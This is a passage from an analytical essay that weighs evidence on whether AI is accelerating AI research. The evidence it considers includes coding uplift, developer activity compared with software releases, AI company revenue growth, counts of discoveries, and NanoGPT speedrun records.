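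Kwa calculated with Greenblatt's exponents that an uplift of 2.8 would make research about 1.8 times as fast if experiment compute stayed the same. If algorithms account for half of overall progress, as in the example of yearly triplings, overall progress would be about 1.4 times as fast. That equals METR's estimate with all developers included but is well below 1.9. The 1.4 and 1.9 figures can both be right because AI also helps with work other than coding and had improved further by October.

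Code counts don't reflect how lucky researchers are in the ideas they test. A researcher who tests a hundred bad ideas merges as much code as one who tests a hundred good ones, so the same eightfold rise in merged code could accompany any amount of progress.

### What happens to programmers' extra output?

Studies of ordinary software developers show that results can grow much less than activity. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is better evidence than lines of code, because someone had to accept each change and the firm had to keep it. But developers told to double their output can also raise the count by splitting their work into smaller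 changes.

Getting people to accept a code change is harder than getting it through automatic tests. METR's *Notes* report that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing changes that recent AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads also didn't rise to match. If both figures describe the same developers, activity rose to 2.8 times its old level and releases to 1.3 times, an elasticity of about 0.25. At that elasticity, ten times the activity would bring only 1.8 times as many releases.

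The gap between activity and releases looks like an ordinary bottleneck. Someone has to decide what to build, review it, test it and find users for it, and AI sped up those steps less than it sped up writing code. Software projects fail unpredictably, but a fixed failure rate would not make releases rise more slowly than activity. If one project in five had always reached release, 2.8 times as many projects would still have produced 2.8 times as many releases. So something must have limited how many projects developers could finish, or the extra activity went into projects that were less likely to succeed or into changes that no release needed.

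These results don't transfer easily to AI companies. A training method doesn't need customers to improve a model, and a company can test it automatically. Review may still limit AI companies in a similar way, though, because agents can write far more code than people can read.

Revenue is another measure of what AI is worth to its users, and its growth has accelerated. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But he pointed out that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate rises as Anthropic's share of the revenue rises. For example, if one company earns $9 billion and triples its revenue each year, while another earns $1 billion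 and grows tenfold each year, their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth has accelerated.

### Counting discoveries and records

Discoveries are a more direct measure of progress than code or revenue. In one of METR's notes, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms over time, looking for signs that language models had raised the rate. Anyone can check these discoveries, and they come from whole fields rather than one company. But important discoveries are rare. A field that averages four major discoveries a year will have eight or more in about 5% of years by chance alone, so a doubling in a single year is weak evidence of a speedup. A field that averages 40 smaller ones will almost never reach 80 by chance, but small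 discoveries vary more in value.

Comparing the three fields could help separate the causes, because they depend on experiments to different degrees. A proof needs no experiment, and testing whether a security flaw is real usually takes seconds, but testing a new training algorithm may take days on many chips. If AI helped equally with the thinking in all three, a smaller rise in new algorithms would suggest that experiments are the bottleneck. But a smaller rise could also occur because AI helps less with the thinking behind algorithms, or because companies keep new ones secret.

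METR's other note is about the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time. METR separated the contributions by people from those by AI agents. The contest measures progress in algorithms directly, because the target stays the same while the training time falls. Each run takes only minutes, so contestants can try an idea almost as soon as they have it, and a shortage of chips limits them much less than it limits an AI company. If agents multiplied the number of attempts and the record still fell no faster, the likely reasons would be that the ideas were poor or that good ones were getting harder to find.

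However, the number of records would be a poor measure of the return on effort. If attempts were independent draws, going from 1,000 to 10,000 attempts would add only about 2.3 records, so a steady flow of records could reflect a huge increase in effort. Contestants build on each other's work, so records should come more often than that, but METR would also need to know how many attempts failed, which a list of winners doesn't show. And because the model is small, the contest can't identify methods that help only at a much larger scale.
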